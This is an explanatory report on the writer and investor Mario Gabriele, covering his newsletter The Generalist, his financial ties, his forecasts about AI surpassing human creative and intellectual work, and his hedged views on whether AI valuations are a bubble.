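# Mario Gabriele's views on AI progress, AI safety and the AI investment boom

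## Who is Mario Gabriele, and which views in The Generalist are his own?

Mario Gabriele is a writer and venture capital investor who founded The Generalist, a newsletter and podcast about technology companies and the people who fund them. He started the newsletter in late 2019, raised a small venture fund in 2022, and is now a partner at Hummingbird Ventures, an investment firm that began in Belgium. The Generalist has covered how quickly artificial intelligence is improving, whether investors are paying too much for it, how much power it gives to a few companies, and how dangerous it could become. Despite this coverage, Gabriele's own views can be hard to identify, because guests supply much of the material, some of his essays are open only to paying subscribers, and he earns part of his living from the industry he writes about.

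A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Scaling means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Capex (capital expenditure) here means mainly spending on data centres and chips. A bubble is a period in which prices or investment rise beyond what later earnings can justify.

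### Career and method

Gabriele described his early career in Metamuse's *Narrative with Mario Gabriele* (2022), an episode of a podcast by the team behind the iPad and Mac app Muse. He grew up in London with an American mother and an Italian father, went to college in the United States, and expected to become a lawyer and then move into the public sector. He changed his mind while working at a law firm, where he spent much of his time reading the technology news site TechCrunch and came to think that the changes he cared about were coming from technology companies rather than from government or nonprofits. Among other things, he then drafted a novel, spent a summer cooking in a Michelin-starred restaurant and earned a master's degree in international development. He went on to join a startup for freelancers, which Fiverr bought, and then Charge Ventures, a New York firm that invests in very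 young companies.

The Generalist grew out of that last job. A former boss suggested that an investor should write about technology in public. Gabriele was already getting up early to work on his novel, and he used that time for a weekly newsletter instead. He says he began in late 2019 and went full-time in August 2020. YesPress' *Mario Gabriele*, an unsigned profile, says he wrote the first article on a flight in August 2019 and called the newsletter "Brunch Briefing". His own start date is less exact but safer to use.

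On Metamuse, he said he wanted a publication with the research depth of equity analysis and a style closer to the New Yorker than to a hedge fund. A typical piece told the story of one company, crypto project, venture fund or trend, because people remember stories better than dry summaries. Thinking aloud, he defined a narrative as something like "data plus tension". A profile written this way has a protagonist who wants something and faces obstacles, and it tends to give the founder's ambition more room than a credit analyst would.

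Two other remarks from the same conversation bear on how he later approached AI, although the episode came out on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His coverage of Helium, a crypto project with a broad but little-used network, had started a public argument. Gabriele said he finds it extremely exciting to see something very novel working in some meaningful way, though he allowed that there was also value in people listing what was not working. He also warned that a company's story invites outsiders to dream along with it, and that when the fantasy takes over, it becomes "almost religious" and ends like WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed. So he leans towards new technology by temperament, but has a clear idea of how enthusiasm for it goes wrong.

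Gabriele has since discussed his method again, in a 2026 interview for the podcast Dialectic. Dahl published notes on the interview in *Reality is Story-Shaped*. In Dahl's paraphrase, Gabriele distrusts a founder's story that is too polished, looks for what the founder left out, and goes into conversations as a student. He also argues that a good investment rationale fits on a napkin. The paraphrase is second-hand, but Gabriele's own writing supports this last point. In *Lessons of a First-Time Fund Manager*, Gabriele (2026) similarly wrote that the best investors often need little more than a sentence.

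In an earlier interview, in March 2025, Gabriele spoke with the entrepreneur Auren Hoffman for 49 minutes about the venture business. The topics listed in the description of World of DaaS's *Mario Gabriele* (2025) include why 70 to 80 per cent of venture capitalists destroy value, the sale of startup shares before a company goes public, the neglect of ideas in technology, and "mullet capitalism". AI is not on the list. Gabriele had already written a signed essay titled *Mullet Capitalists*, about how new fund managers could survive what the subtitle called an "extinction event" in venture capital. The description does not attribute the claim about destroyed value to either man, so it is not enough evidence to treat the figure as Gabriele's estimate.

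### Two investing jobs

In 2022 Gabriele announced a fund, Generalist Capital, in his newsletter. The Generalist gave its size as $12.25 million, above a target of $10 million, and offered readers a few remaining places. He planned to invest about $300,000 in each of roughly 20 young startups, concentrating on crypto, financial technology and emerging markets. AI was not one of the three areas, and he expected about half the investments to be crypto-related. In his February 2026 essay Gabriele called the fund a "$15 million vehicle" without explaining the difference, though late subscriptions from readers may account for some of it. He also wrote that the fund had made its last new investments and that he probably wouldn't know how good the portfolio was for another six to ten years.

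The other job is at Hummingbird, which Barend Van den Brande founded in 2010. Before Gabriele worked there, The Generalist profiled the firm in *The Best Venture Firm You’ve Never Heard Of*. The profile is undated, but it places the founding thirteen years earlier, which points to 2023. It drew on more than four months of research and nearly twenty sources, including the firm's founders, entrepreneurs it had backed and managers of other funds. It reported that each of Hummingbird's first three funds had returned more than ten times its investors' money after fees. It attributed these results to the partners' unusual method. They treat the founder as about 80 per cent of the decision, look for neurodivergent people who have lived through real trauma, and invest more when a company nearly dies. The profile is admiring throughout.

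Gabriele has joined Hummingbird, but the date is less certain. Dahl described him in 2026 as a partner who had joined "earlier this year", and F4 Fund's profile of Hummingbird lists him as a partner. YesPress says he started as a venture partner, usually a looser, part-time role, in January 2025 and became a full partner in March 2026. Both dates come from an unsigned page. The earlier date matters for anyone reading his work on AI because, if it is right, he already had a tie to Hummingbird throughout 2025, when he was regularly writing and interviewing.

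### Telling his views from other people's

The Generalist has always included work by other writers, so a view published there may not be Gabriele's. Danco (2021), in *The next evolution of the Internet Newsletter*, introduced it to his readers as mostly Gabriele's work, with guest writers in several recurring segments. One of these, the S-1 Club, brought in investors and company operators to analyze the filings of firms about to go public.

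The best evidence of Gabriele's views is a signed essay in the first person. It shows what he was willing to publish as his own view on a given date, though he may have changed his mind since. His profiles need more care because he often writes from his subject's point of view. The Hummingbird profile, for example, includes the advice "Forget about flocking to a hot new market" without quotation marks. The surrounding sentences make it clear that this is Hummingbird's doctrine, but out of context it would look like Gabriele telling investors to stay away from AI.

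A claim that Gabriele makes in his own voice on the podcast counts as his own statement. His questions and introductions are weaker evidence. They show which subjects he thinks deserve an hour and which premises he will grant to keep a conversation going, but interviewers often put forward a view they reject in order to hear the reply. The written notes to an episode are weaker still, because they credit an outside company with the show's production and marketing, and its staff may have drafted them. The notes can also include advertising. Those to an episode from The Generalist (2022) describe the returns of an art-investment service as "pretty impressive if you ask me", but the line is part of a sponsor's promotion and is not good evidence of Gabriele's view of the art market.

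A guest's statements in The Generalist are evidence of Gabriele's views only if he endorses them. On 14 April 2026, he published an interview with Tudor Achim, chief executive of the mathematical AI startup Harmonic. The text opens with a bold forecast from Achim: "Within 2 or 3 years, AI mathematicians will surpass human mathematicians" on any specific mathematical task. The newsletter's feed lists Gabriele as the post's author because he runs the publication, so anyone searching for his predictions about AI would find this one under his byline. The summary line, which refers to what happens "when" AI surpasses human mathematicians, also describes what Achim covers. According to the more cautious notes further down, Achim believes this "could" happen.

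The same rule applies to "The Bitter Religion", a guest essay on scaling. Gabriele published it, which shows that he thought the argument was worth his readers' time but doesn't show that he agreed with it.

The paywall also limits the evidence. Sidestack, a newsletter directory, lists a paid subscription at $22 a month or $220 a year, with "occasional public posts" for free readers. The podcast and the full fund announcement are free, but *Lessons of a First-Time Fund Manager* is a paid post, and non-subscribers can read only the introduction and 22 of the lessons. The last free lesson is about AI. Gabriele wrote that investors who are not well placed to catch a wave should not chase it, because they could "burn an entire vintage on second-and third-rate AI companies". A vintage is the set of investments a fund makes in one period. This is Gabriele's own view, but it is only advice to small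 fund managers about companies they can get into, and he could also think that the best AI companies are worth any price. If the free part of such an essay doesn't mention a subject, that reveals little about his views, since he may discuss it in the paid part.

### His financial interests

Gabriele has been open about much of this. A standing notice under the fund announcement warned that The Generalist's work may feature companies in which he or his fund has invested, but it didn't identify them.

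The fund was meant to create some of the overlap between Gabriele's writing and his investing. He pitched Generalist Capital as a way to help founders with "narrative power", and promised that as they did extraordinary things, "we will be there to tell their stories". He takes a yearly fee of 2 per cent for four years, about $245,000 a year on the announced sum, and 20 per cent of any profits, so he gains when the public thinks well of the companies he holds. The Generalist also had a partner program, through which it made profiles in close cooperation with the companies they covered, using internal documents and hours of conversation with founders. Gabriele wrote in The Generalist that after such work he felt he was "on the inside rather than the outside" and wanted all of these companies to win. One of them, the health startup Levels, is also on his list of personal investments.

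Gabriele's ties to the fund's backers are a second interest. Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon, of the large venture firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), invested in Generalist Capital as limited partners, who supply money without running the fund. The fund's announcement lists them as individuals, with their firm in brackets, so it doesn't establish that a16z itself invested. Gabriele wrote that the limited partners also included founders and investors he had covered in the newsletter. The founders of the crypto fund Multicoin Capital are one example.

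Sponsors pay for part of the podcast. In April 2026 they were Brex, Guru and Rippling, which all sell software or financial services to businesses. Guru advertised its product as an AI "source of truth" for work. Brex's co-founder Henrique Dubugras is also a limited partner in the fund.

Hummingbird gives him his most direct connection to AI. As of September 2026, the firm's European investments listed by Tech.eu, a news site on European technology, included Olix, a British designer of AI chips, Lovable, a Swedish company whose product writes software from plain-language requests, and Leya, which makes an AI assistant for lawyers. The listed amounts are €185 million for Olix, €6.8 million for Lovable and €9.7 million for Leya. These appear to be the sizes of the whole funding rounds, so Hummingbird's own share would be smaller. The firm is not an AI specialist, and Tech.eu describes it as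 most active in software and gaming. Still, a partner at a venture firm normally shares in its profits, and these companies would suffer if investors stopped funding AI or strict regulation slowed their customers.

Such ties could shape coverage without any dishonesty. An editor with friends and backers in venture capital can easily book investors and founders, and may never interview the industry's critics. He may avoid hard questions when he hopes to invest alongside a guest's firm. He may also come to see the world as the people around him do, which is perhaps the most likely effect and the hardest to detect. None of this shows that Gabriele's ties have distorted his judgement, and his interests conflict. He has some reason to doubt the AI boom because his own fund went mostly into other fields, but some reason to believe in it as a partner at Hummingbird. The ties matter most where he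 and a guest share them. For instance, he interviewed Martin Casado about AI investment when Casado was a partner at a16z, the firm that Andreessen co-founded.

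## How fast and how far does he think AI will go?

Gabriele expects AI to match and then surpass people at creative and intellectual work, and he first wrote this two weeks after ChatGPT came out. He is much vaguer about when it will happen and tends to write "soon". The public parts of his signed essays contain only one AI forecast that gives a number of years.

### Endless media

Gabriele's *Endless Media*, published in The Generalist on 13 December 2022, forecasts that people will stop waiting for artists to make books, films and songs, and will order them from AI on demand, with the setting, plot and tone they want. He set three conditions. The work has to be good enough to hold attention, and eventually as good as human work. It has to arrive quickly enough for its medium, since a commuter won't wait minutes for each song but might wait that long for a film. And it has to be cheap enough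 that consumers will give their money or attention for it. The crypto site Coinlive has reposted what appears to be the full text.

He then tried the AI tools available at the time. Midjourney, an image generator, made a pleasing seascape in seconds for a few cents. ChatGPT wrote short stories in the style of several novelists, but it copied their favourite words and settings rather than the way they wrote sentences. Its imitation of Nabokov, for example, included a beautiful woman but no wordplay. Gabriele still found the results "frighteningly good", but he thought AI was not close to producing a television drama to rival *Succession*.

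Near the start he wrote that it "seems inevitable" that models will improve until a new Hemingway novel is as easy to make as a ChatGPT story. Later he left open whether there is a technical path to that point, and admitted that without one the essay was a thought experiment. His case for further progress was mostly extrapolation from the speed of recent releases and from rumours about GPT-4, then OpenAI's next model. He concluded that "betting against rapid progress in generative AI increasingly feels like an untenable position". That has held up very well for the technology in general, but it is weaker support for the claim about great novels, because a model can get much better at many tasks without getting better at writing novels.

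Gabriele was also uneasy about what he predicted. He thought it unfair that AI companies had trained their models on artists' work, and he rejected the usual defence that AI learns as people do, since no person can take in five billion images. He expected "centaurs", teams of a human and a machine, to do well for a while, as they once did in chess until the human partner became unnecessary. He thought writers might become editors and painters might become art directors, but that AI would probably take over those jobs too. He said he hoped he was wrong, partly because he is a writer himself.

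His only forecast with a date came a month later in *Social's Next Wave*, an essay that mentions Discord's January 2023 purchase of the app Gas as that week's news. According to readers' highlights on Glasp, a site where people share saved passages, Gabriele wrote that in ten years it may be normal to talk to AI friends at least as often as to human ones. He called the prospect of synthetic friends and loved ones dystopian but "eminently plausible". The forecast is for 2033, but the word "may" makes it hard to prove wrong.

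*The History of AI in 7 Experiments* (Gabriele, 2023) was published on 23 April 2023. Non-subscribers can read little beyond its subtitle, which mentions "breakthroughs, surprises, and failures". One of the seven experiments may be SHRDLU, an early program that moved blocks around a simulated world in response to typed English. Gabriele discussed SHRDLU with the roboticist Karol Hausman in a March 2026 interview, and the episode notes link to the essay.

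### The burden of knowledge

Gabriele made his most far-reaching claim two months after the history, in *AI and The Burden of Knowledge* (Gabriele, 2023), which he called "a story of superior intelligence and possible obsolescence". He borrows from fable and calls AI "the Encephalon", but the argument is a serious forecast. The essay is for paying subscribers, but Glasp users have saved dozens of passages, enough to follow the main steps. Some of these are Gabriele's quotations from other people.

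The underlying idea comes from the economist Benjamin Jones. Inventors have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. Each discovery gives the next generation more to learn, so they start later. Gabriele cites Jones's finding that the peak age for producing a great invention rose from about 30 in 1900 to nearly 40 in 2000. Jones also found that inventors don't make up for the late start by achieving more in middle age, and he estimated that they lose 30 per cent of their lifetime potential. For example, a scientist who does good work until 55 would have thirty productive years if she were ready at 25, but only twenty-one, or 30 per cent fewer, if she were ready at 34.

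Gabriele pictures knowledge as a mountain that humanity is tunneling into. As the tunnel gets longer, people spend more of their lives walking to the rockface and have less time to dig.

Other evidence is consistent with this. Westover's *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* describes Jones's work as documenting a significant long-run shift towards older inventors. In One Useful Thing's *And the great gears begin to turn*, the business professor Ethan Mollick cites a related estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. But the burden doesn't grow in every field, because new theories sometimes make old learning unnecessary. After Kepler, astronomers could do without Ptolemy's system of circles within circles. Having less to unlearn can also be an advantage. In another essay,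 *Where Do Great Ideas Come From?*, Gabriele reported a 2014 study in which people from outside a field had more original ideas about its problems than people inside it, although experts found those ideas less immediately useful.

AI could lighten the burden by helping people reach the frontier sooner, through teaching them and condensing what they need to read, or by doing the research itself. Mollick hoped AI would get innovation moving again. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, modelled the first route mathematically, with AI condensing existing knowledge and people recombining it into new ideas. They found that AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. In between, faster progress in AI can slow innovation, because AI filters out information that later turns out to matter.

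Gabriele thinks the first route is temporary. AI's discoveries could speed up human learning "for a time", but he expects AI to take over the work of discovery. It does not die or decline with age, so it doesn't have to start again with every generation, and its progress speeds up as ours slows down. He also thinks durability is AI's greatest advantage only for now, and that "soon, we will be less capable, too". People would then be like a toad that cannot learn Archimedes' principle however well you teach it, or a pet dog that enjoys central heating without knowing where the warmth comes from. He sees a possible remedy in connecting brains to computers, as the company Neuralink hopes to do.

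The second claim matters most, and it does not follow from the first. An immortal student of ordinary ability would reach the frontier and stay there, but people could still understand what it found. Humans would end up like the toad only if AI could also think thoughts that people cannot follow even with help. Gabriele may have argued for this elsewhere in the essay, but in the saved passages he mostly asserts it and illustrates it with animals.

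### Devices, scaling and stories for one reader

His next forecast, "The Year AI Gets a Better Body", was about hardware. The Generalist's *Artificial Intelligence* archive page dates it to 4 January 2024. The article's subtitle says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jony Ive, the former Apple designer, were working on an AI device. Eight days earlier, Gurman (2023) had reported in *OpenAI calls in Apple’s iPhone design boss* that the two were recruiting an Apple veteran for the project.

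If the title meant that this device would arrive in 2024, Gabriele was at least two years early. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive in January as saying that the company was "on track" to unveil it in the second half of the year. In July, in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) was still piecing together what it might be. This is a mild miss, since Gabriele may also have had other companies' devices in mind. It suggests that he can be right about where an industry is heading but too optimistic about the date.

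The Generalist's most dramatic headline about AI's future is on an essay by Michael Dempsey, who runs the venture firm Compound, rather than one by Gabriele. *The Bitter Religion* (Dempsey, 2024) describes a "holy war" over scaling laws, the observed regularities in how much models gain from scaling. Some researchers expect these gains to continue to AGI and beyond, and others expect them to fade unless someone finds new methods. Dempsey begins with Pascal's argument for living as if God exists and remarks that religion is "entirely unprovable in either direction". The rest of the essay is only available to paying subscribers. In the public parts of his own essays, Gabriele argues from how quickly new products have improved and from the fact that AI doesn't age, rather than from scaling laws.

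He returned to the future of fiction in "Audience of One", dated 10 April 2025. The essay, subtitled "Every story is written for you alone", is another forecast. The technology journalist John Battelle answered it that month in Battelle Media's *Should AI Write Our Fiction?* (2025). In the passages Battelle quotes, Gabriele argues that the "logical narrative endpoint" of AI is a separate version of every story for every reader. *War and Peace* is hard for a modern reader because of its unfamiliar history and its "maze of patronyms", and AI could remove such obstacles. Gabriele sees no reason why a pensioner in Little Rock and a young mother in Bangladesh should read exactly the same story.

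Battelle replied that the obstacles are much of the point. He rewrote a passage of *The Phantom Tollbooth*, a children's novel about a bored city boy, for an imaginary suburban 13-year-old, replacing the tall buildings with strip malls and the phonograph with a games console. He found the result easier but worse. He also argued that readers want to meet a particular author's mind and to share a book with other people. This is mainly an objection to wanting stories made for one reader, which AI could still produce. But it also bears on the forecast, because if enough readers agree with Battelle, such stories will exist alongside shared ones instead of replacing them.

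In 2022 Gabriele raised much the same worry. He pointed out that almost every literate child of the 1990s who was not poor had some relationship to *Harry Potter*, and asked what common language people would lose if each consumed custom-made media. He also suggested that readers might come to value human writing as they value handmade goods. By Battelle's account, Gabriele is more confident and much less troubled in the 2025 essay, but Battelle was writing to refute it and may have left out Gabriele's doubts.

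### The forecasts of 2026

In spring 2026, The Generalist's forecasts about AI came mainly from podcast guests, most of whom were building it. Hausman's company, Physical Intelligence, has raised more than $1 billion on the theory that scaling can do for robots what it did for language models. Casado doubts that AGI is a useful way to frame the debate. Achim's forecast about human mathematicians is the most testable. He gave a timeframe of two or three years in his April 2026 interview with Gabriele, which means April 2029 at the latest. He rejected estimates of a decade.

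Achim's company, Harmonic, makes a system called Aristotle. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Achim calls hallucinations, the false statements that AI models make up, an engine of creativity. This is more plausible when proofs are checked, because the model can try unlikely ideas and Lean will reject the ones that fail.

The episode notes do not include Gabriele's reply. They show that the segment on the timeline lasted 64 seconds before the conversation moved on to Aristotle, which left little time for a challenge. Earlier, the two spent about a minute and a half on whether AI can make art with true intent, a question close to the subjects of Gabriele's own essays.

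Less than eight months later, Achim's forecast looks cautious, if anything. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems, in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November. AI has already beaten human mathematicians at some of the hardest tasks they set themselves, but Achim's claim covers any task, so it also requires AI to beat them at less publicized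 ones.

Mathematicians have begun to ask Gabriele's question about obsolescence too. At their international congress, Steve Strogatz said on Quanta's *The Joy of Why* that the stakes were "pretty high for the future of math". Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* reported that some experts think AI threatens the field's existence.

So far, the same results also count against the toad. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify. When an Anthropic model refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified its proof and strengthened the result. People failed to find these results, but they can understand and improve on them. If that changes, Lean offers some protection because it can confirm a proof that nobody understands. In the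 burden of knowledge essay, Gabriele quotes the question of whether people should act "on faith alone" when they cannot fathom an AI's reasoning. Lean partly answers that question for mathematics, but medicine and government have no equivalent.

Gabriele's own recent remarks are milder. On 3 November 2026 he introduced an interview with Joon Sung Park, whose company Simile builds AI models of real people to predict how they will behave. Park had simulated the conversation before they met. Gabriele said he did not know how closely he had matched his "facsimile", but wished he did. He sounds curious and unalarmed, and he makes no prediction.

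The best current measure of pace comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published on 20 November 2026, reports on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely software work, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon roughly tenfold in a year. Gabriele expected this kind of acceleration in 2022 and 2023, but he named no rate, so the figure supports only his general expectation. It doesn't test his claims about fiction, because METR's tasks are nothing like writing a novel.

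## Does he think the AI investment boom is a bubble?

Gabriele suspects that AI is in a bubble, but he has avoided committing to that view. He has called valuations "spicy" and the cycle "torrid", but has also said it "remains to be seen" how far AI is a bubble. He is much more confident in the technology than in its valuations. He was already making this distinction in 2023, when a reader asked him about venture capital as a whole.

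### Venture capital after 2021

In *Ask Mario*, Gabriele (2023) answered a question from David Salmon, an executive at the streaming service Tubi. Salmon asked whether venture capital had grown so much over the previous decade because interest rates were close to zero or because technology had really become more important.

Gabriele expected "significant pain in the short term". Many firms had invested heavily in the boom of 2021 and now held stakes in companies that would either close or raise money at much lower valuations. He thought their backers would be reluctant to invest in another fund and would keep their money for managers with long records. Some gifted newcomers would fail when they needed only a little more time. He accepted that cheap money had inflated the market, and he called 2021 an "incontinent fever dream". His answer doesn't mention that he published a series that year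 on FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in November 2022, or that his own fund leaned towards crypto.

He still believed in technology, pointing out that the iPhone was only sixteen years old and its impact had "just begun". He mentioned AI once, listing it with biotech and crypto as things that might bring anything, "for better and worse". He based his forecast on the dotcom boom, when venture investment spiked in 1999, plunged in 2000, sank to 1995 levels and then grew steadily. He expected a few quiet years this time too, followed by irregular growth. He partly blamed low interest rates for both booms, but the comparison is loose because the Federal Reserve's main rate was around 5 per cent in the late 1990s and close to zero in 2021.

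The forecast is hard to prove wrong, because almost any growing industry recovers if you wait long enough. But it does show that Gabriele sees bubbles as costly for people who invest at the wrong time and fairly harmless to the technology.

### What he has written about AI valuations

In December 2025 Gabriele published "Bubble Memory", an interview with Steve Case, who ran the internet company AOL during the dotcom boom. In the introduction he wrote that we seemed to be in "yet another torrid cycle", which could be bigger than the one Case lived through. He cited an analyst's report that put the AI bubble at 17 times the size of the dotcom bubble and four times that of the 2008 financial crisis. He didn't name the analyst or explain what the report measured, so the multiples mean very little. He also described investors "gasping for breath" as they fill founders' pockets with cash. But in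 one of his questions to Case, he said it remained to be seen to what extent AI was a bubble.

He was just as cautious in January 2026. In the introduction to "What to Watch in 2026", he mentioned "growing unease about AI valuations" and the possibility of a bubble "primed to burst", shortly after noting that Anthropic was raising $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation. He doesn't discuss capital spending in either introduction, so he leaves open whether the data centres will earn back what they cost.

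For the rest of the January piece, Gabriele asked more than 45 investors and thinkers which company, market or trend most deserved attention that year. The Generalist had used a similar format in 2022 and 2023 for "What to Watch in AI", a series in which investors picked startups. The format is good for finding interesting companies, but contributors don't have to say what a company is worth or which ones to avoid, and investors have an obvious reason to pick companies they already own. Gabriele warned readers that the 2026 picks were not investment advice and promised that one entry would expose "an AI myth", but a reader could still follow such a series without learning whether its contributors thought AI was overpriced.

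In February 2026, Gabriele told new fund managers that a hot deal is not necessarily a good one. He also told them to look again, "extremely closely", at any startup they think little of but some of the world's best investors have backed. These rules can conflict in a boom, because famous investors often make a deal hot. His own fund ranked in the top 10 to 15 per cent of funds of its age, but he warned that such rankings take about six years to settle.

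### Casado's case for 1996

Gabriele discussed the question at greater length with Martin Casado, who leads infrastructure investing at a16z, in The Generalist's *This feels like 1996* (2025). The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen backs Gabriele's fund. Casado had invested in Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and in World Labs, which turns flat images into 3D scenes, so he had a financial interest in the answer. The episode came out on 7 October 2025, and a16z (2025) released it again on its own podcast on 30 December, which suggests that the firm was happy with how its case came across.

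When Gabriele asked Casado whether the AI boom was closer to 1996 or to 1999, Casado chose 1996. He was a computing student in Flagstaff, Arizona, in the mid-1990s, and he remembers employers from all over the country recruiting from his small mountain town. AI gives him the same feeling.

Casado contrasted the AI boom with the late 1990s, when a company could go public with almost no revenue and the industry leaned on WorldCom, a telecoms company with $40 billion of debt. Today, companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have hundreds of billions of dollars on their balance sheets, are paying for much of the infrastructure, and OpenAI and Cursor have real revenue. He also distinguished AI from the boom of 2021, when the pandemic pushed people online and investment firms such as Tiger Global flooded startups with money. He granted that AI companies need so much capital that nobody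 knows how their finances will look in the long run, but said they can turn that capital into users and revenue. He thought a bubble on the scale of the late 1990s would probably come, but not soon.

Revenue is a weaker test of a bubble than Casado suggests, because a bubble depends on later earnings, and a company can sell a lot of something for less than it costs to supply. Casado said that AI gives a company no inherent protection from competitors. In his account, customers now come on their own, but once growth slows a company will need the usual defences, such as being deeply built into its customers' work. If he is right, today's sales are poor evidence of who will make money later.

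AOL is also an awkward example for him. It had millions of paying subscribers and about $4.8 billion in annual revenue when its value peaked at $222 billion in December 1999. The following month it announced a merger with the media company Time Warner, and the merger failed after the market crashed. Case, who lived through this, told Gabriele that AI would change the world at least as much as the internet did, but he expected only a few AI companies to be wildly successful and a good number to go out of business.

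### What Gabriele challenged and what he let pass

In the Casado interview published by The Generalist (2025), Gabriele appears to have pushed back several times on valuations. The transcript is machine-generated and does not label the speakers, so the attributions here rely on context. After Casado said that you know you are in a bubble when a taxi driver gives you stock tips, Gabriele replied that taxi drivers already knew about AI "very well", and that valuations were getting "spicy", though perhaps not yet at their peak. The two agreed that the market was less overheated than in 2021 and felt more like 2019. Gabriele seems to have guessed that it had another 18 months or two years to run.

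His best point was that if he had been writing big cheques in 2019, he didn't know how many of them would have pleased him in 2022. Venture investors usually can't sell a stake for years, so buying well before the peak helps little if they still own the company after the crash. Casado answered that AI, unlike the boom of 2021, had real use behind it. Gabriele credited him with "a lot of very good cases" but wanted to think about it more. He added that sovereign wealth funds and big companies were now pouring in money, even if Tiger was not. He also accepted that anyone who stayed out could "really miss out".

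Gabriele said he "fully" agreed that AI was creating something valuable, then asked about an MIT study that, as he recalled, found 95 per cent of companies' AI deployments were not delivering value. Casado said the study examined the wrong uses of AI. He said people get value from AI as individuals, by using ChatGPT or Cursor at work, while boards demand official AI projects that staff scramble to build and that mostly fail. This is plausible, and the internet also reached companies slowly. But Casado gave no figure for the individual benefits to set against the study's 95 per cent, and Gabriele moved on without asking for one.

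Gabriele was curious about Casado's method, which starts from markets rather than companies. If three or four very good founders are working in the same area, Casado assumes the area is good, because they are risking years of their lives on it. He then waits until one company leads and tries to invest in it. Gabriele had profiled Hummingbird, which bets mainly on founders, and he asked whether Casado distrusted his own reaction to an impressive founder.

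Gabriele didn't mention the method's main weakness in a boom, which is that founders go where investors are offering money. A crowd of good founders may therefore be a result of the excitement rather than independent evidence that it is justified. Casado has also argued that it is dangerous for early investors to ignore the consensus, because startups need later investors, who follow the consensus more closely as the sums grow. That is sound advice for helping a startup survive, but following the consensus also feeds a boom, and the money could stop suddenly if those later investors all changed their minds.

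The clearest error Gabriele let pass was in Casado's estimate of the market for AI coding. Casado assumed 30 million software developers earning an average of $100,000 a year, calculated their total pay as about $30 trillion, and took 10 per cent of it to get $3 trillion. The correct total is $3 trillion, so a tenth of it is $300 billion. AI companies would have to collect every developer's entire salary to reach $3 trillion a year. The corrected figure is still enormous, but an investor who paid a price based on Casado's would have overpaid tenfold. The mistake spread to the episode notes, where The Generalist advertised a "potential $3 trillion opportunity", and to a16z, which called coding a potential "multi-trillion-dollar market".

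Casado was equally optimistic about 3D content. He argued that when the cost of making something falls to zero, the market for it grows enormously. Nobody used to think of image generation as a market, he said, yet Midjourney makes hundreds of millions of dollars a year from it. This time Gabriele objected, because he thought poor headsets were holding virtual reality back more than a lack of content. He also asked which parts of AI might prove to be a mirage. Casado did not answer the question, saying instead that large general models and combinations of specialised ones would both succeed, and Gabriele moved on to Cursor.

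They agreed most closely about AGI. Casado doesn't believe that adding computing power and data to today's models leads straight to it. He thinks the term encourages "lazy thinking", because people use it to justify whatever they already hope or fear. Gabriele fully agreed about the term and said that it obscures more than it reveals. Setting AGI aside is useful discipline for investors, since the boom then has to pay for itself with products that people will buy. Casado thinks it can, and said that existing AI would create a tremendous amount of value even if research stopped now. But Gabriele didn't withdraw his forecast, in the burden of knowledge essay, that AI will surpass human intelligence.

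### What a bubble can leave behind

Some investors think the boom can be a bubble and still be worth having. *Top AI investors say maybe it's a bubble, but 'bubbles are good for innovation'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported this view from a December 2025 conference where Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures and Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures spoke. Gabriele hinted at something similar that month when he hoped AI would prove more "productive" than the financial crash and linked to an earlier piece in The Generalist on productive bubbles.

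In an infrastructure bubble, excited investors pay for more capacity than customers need. Some of the builders go bankrupt, and new owners buy what they built for a fraction of its cost. If a data centre cost $10 billion and sells for $2 billion, the buyer can charge far less than the builder could and still make a profit. Cheap capacity then makes new businesses possible, which benefits the public, though the original investors don't get their money back. Telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and internet companies later used it to carry video.

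The AI boom may leave less behind than the dotcom boom did. Fibre lasts for decades, while newer AI chips can make old ones uneconomic within a few years. Data centre buildings and their power connections will last longer than the chips, as will the software and what engineers have learned.

Venture Unlocked's *Crazy, and Rational* makes a different case for paying high prices, arguing that each boom produces bigger winners than the last. Google, Amazon and eBay came out of the 1999 boom, and people called Google expensive when it went public in 2004 at about $23 billion. The newsletter also quotes the investor Thomas Laffont, who thought the IPOs of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could be worth more than all the sales and IPOs of venture-backed companies in the past decade. The history is right, but it includes only companies that survived. It also gives investors a reason to wait, because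 Google went public four years after the crash and Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value before recovering.

### The figures of late 2026

Anthropic's flotation has so far favoured the optimists. The company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. That is five times the valuation that accompanied Gabriele's remark about "growing unease" in January. Even allowing for the new shares issued since then, an investor who stayed away out of unease missed a very large gain. Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune that the share price fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above it.

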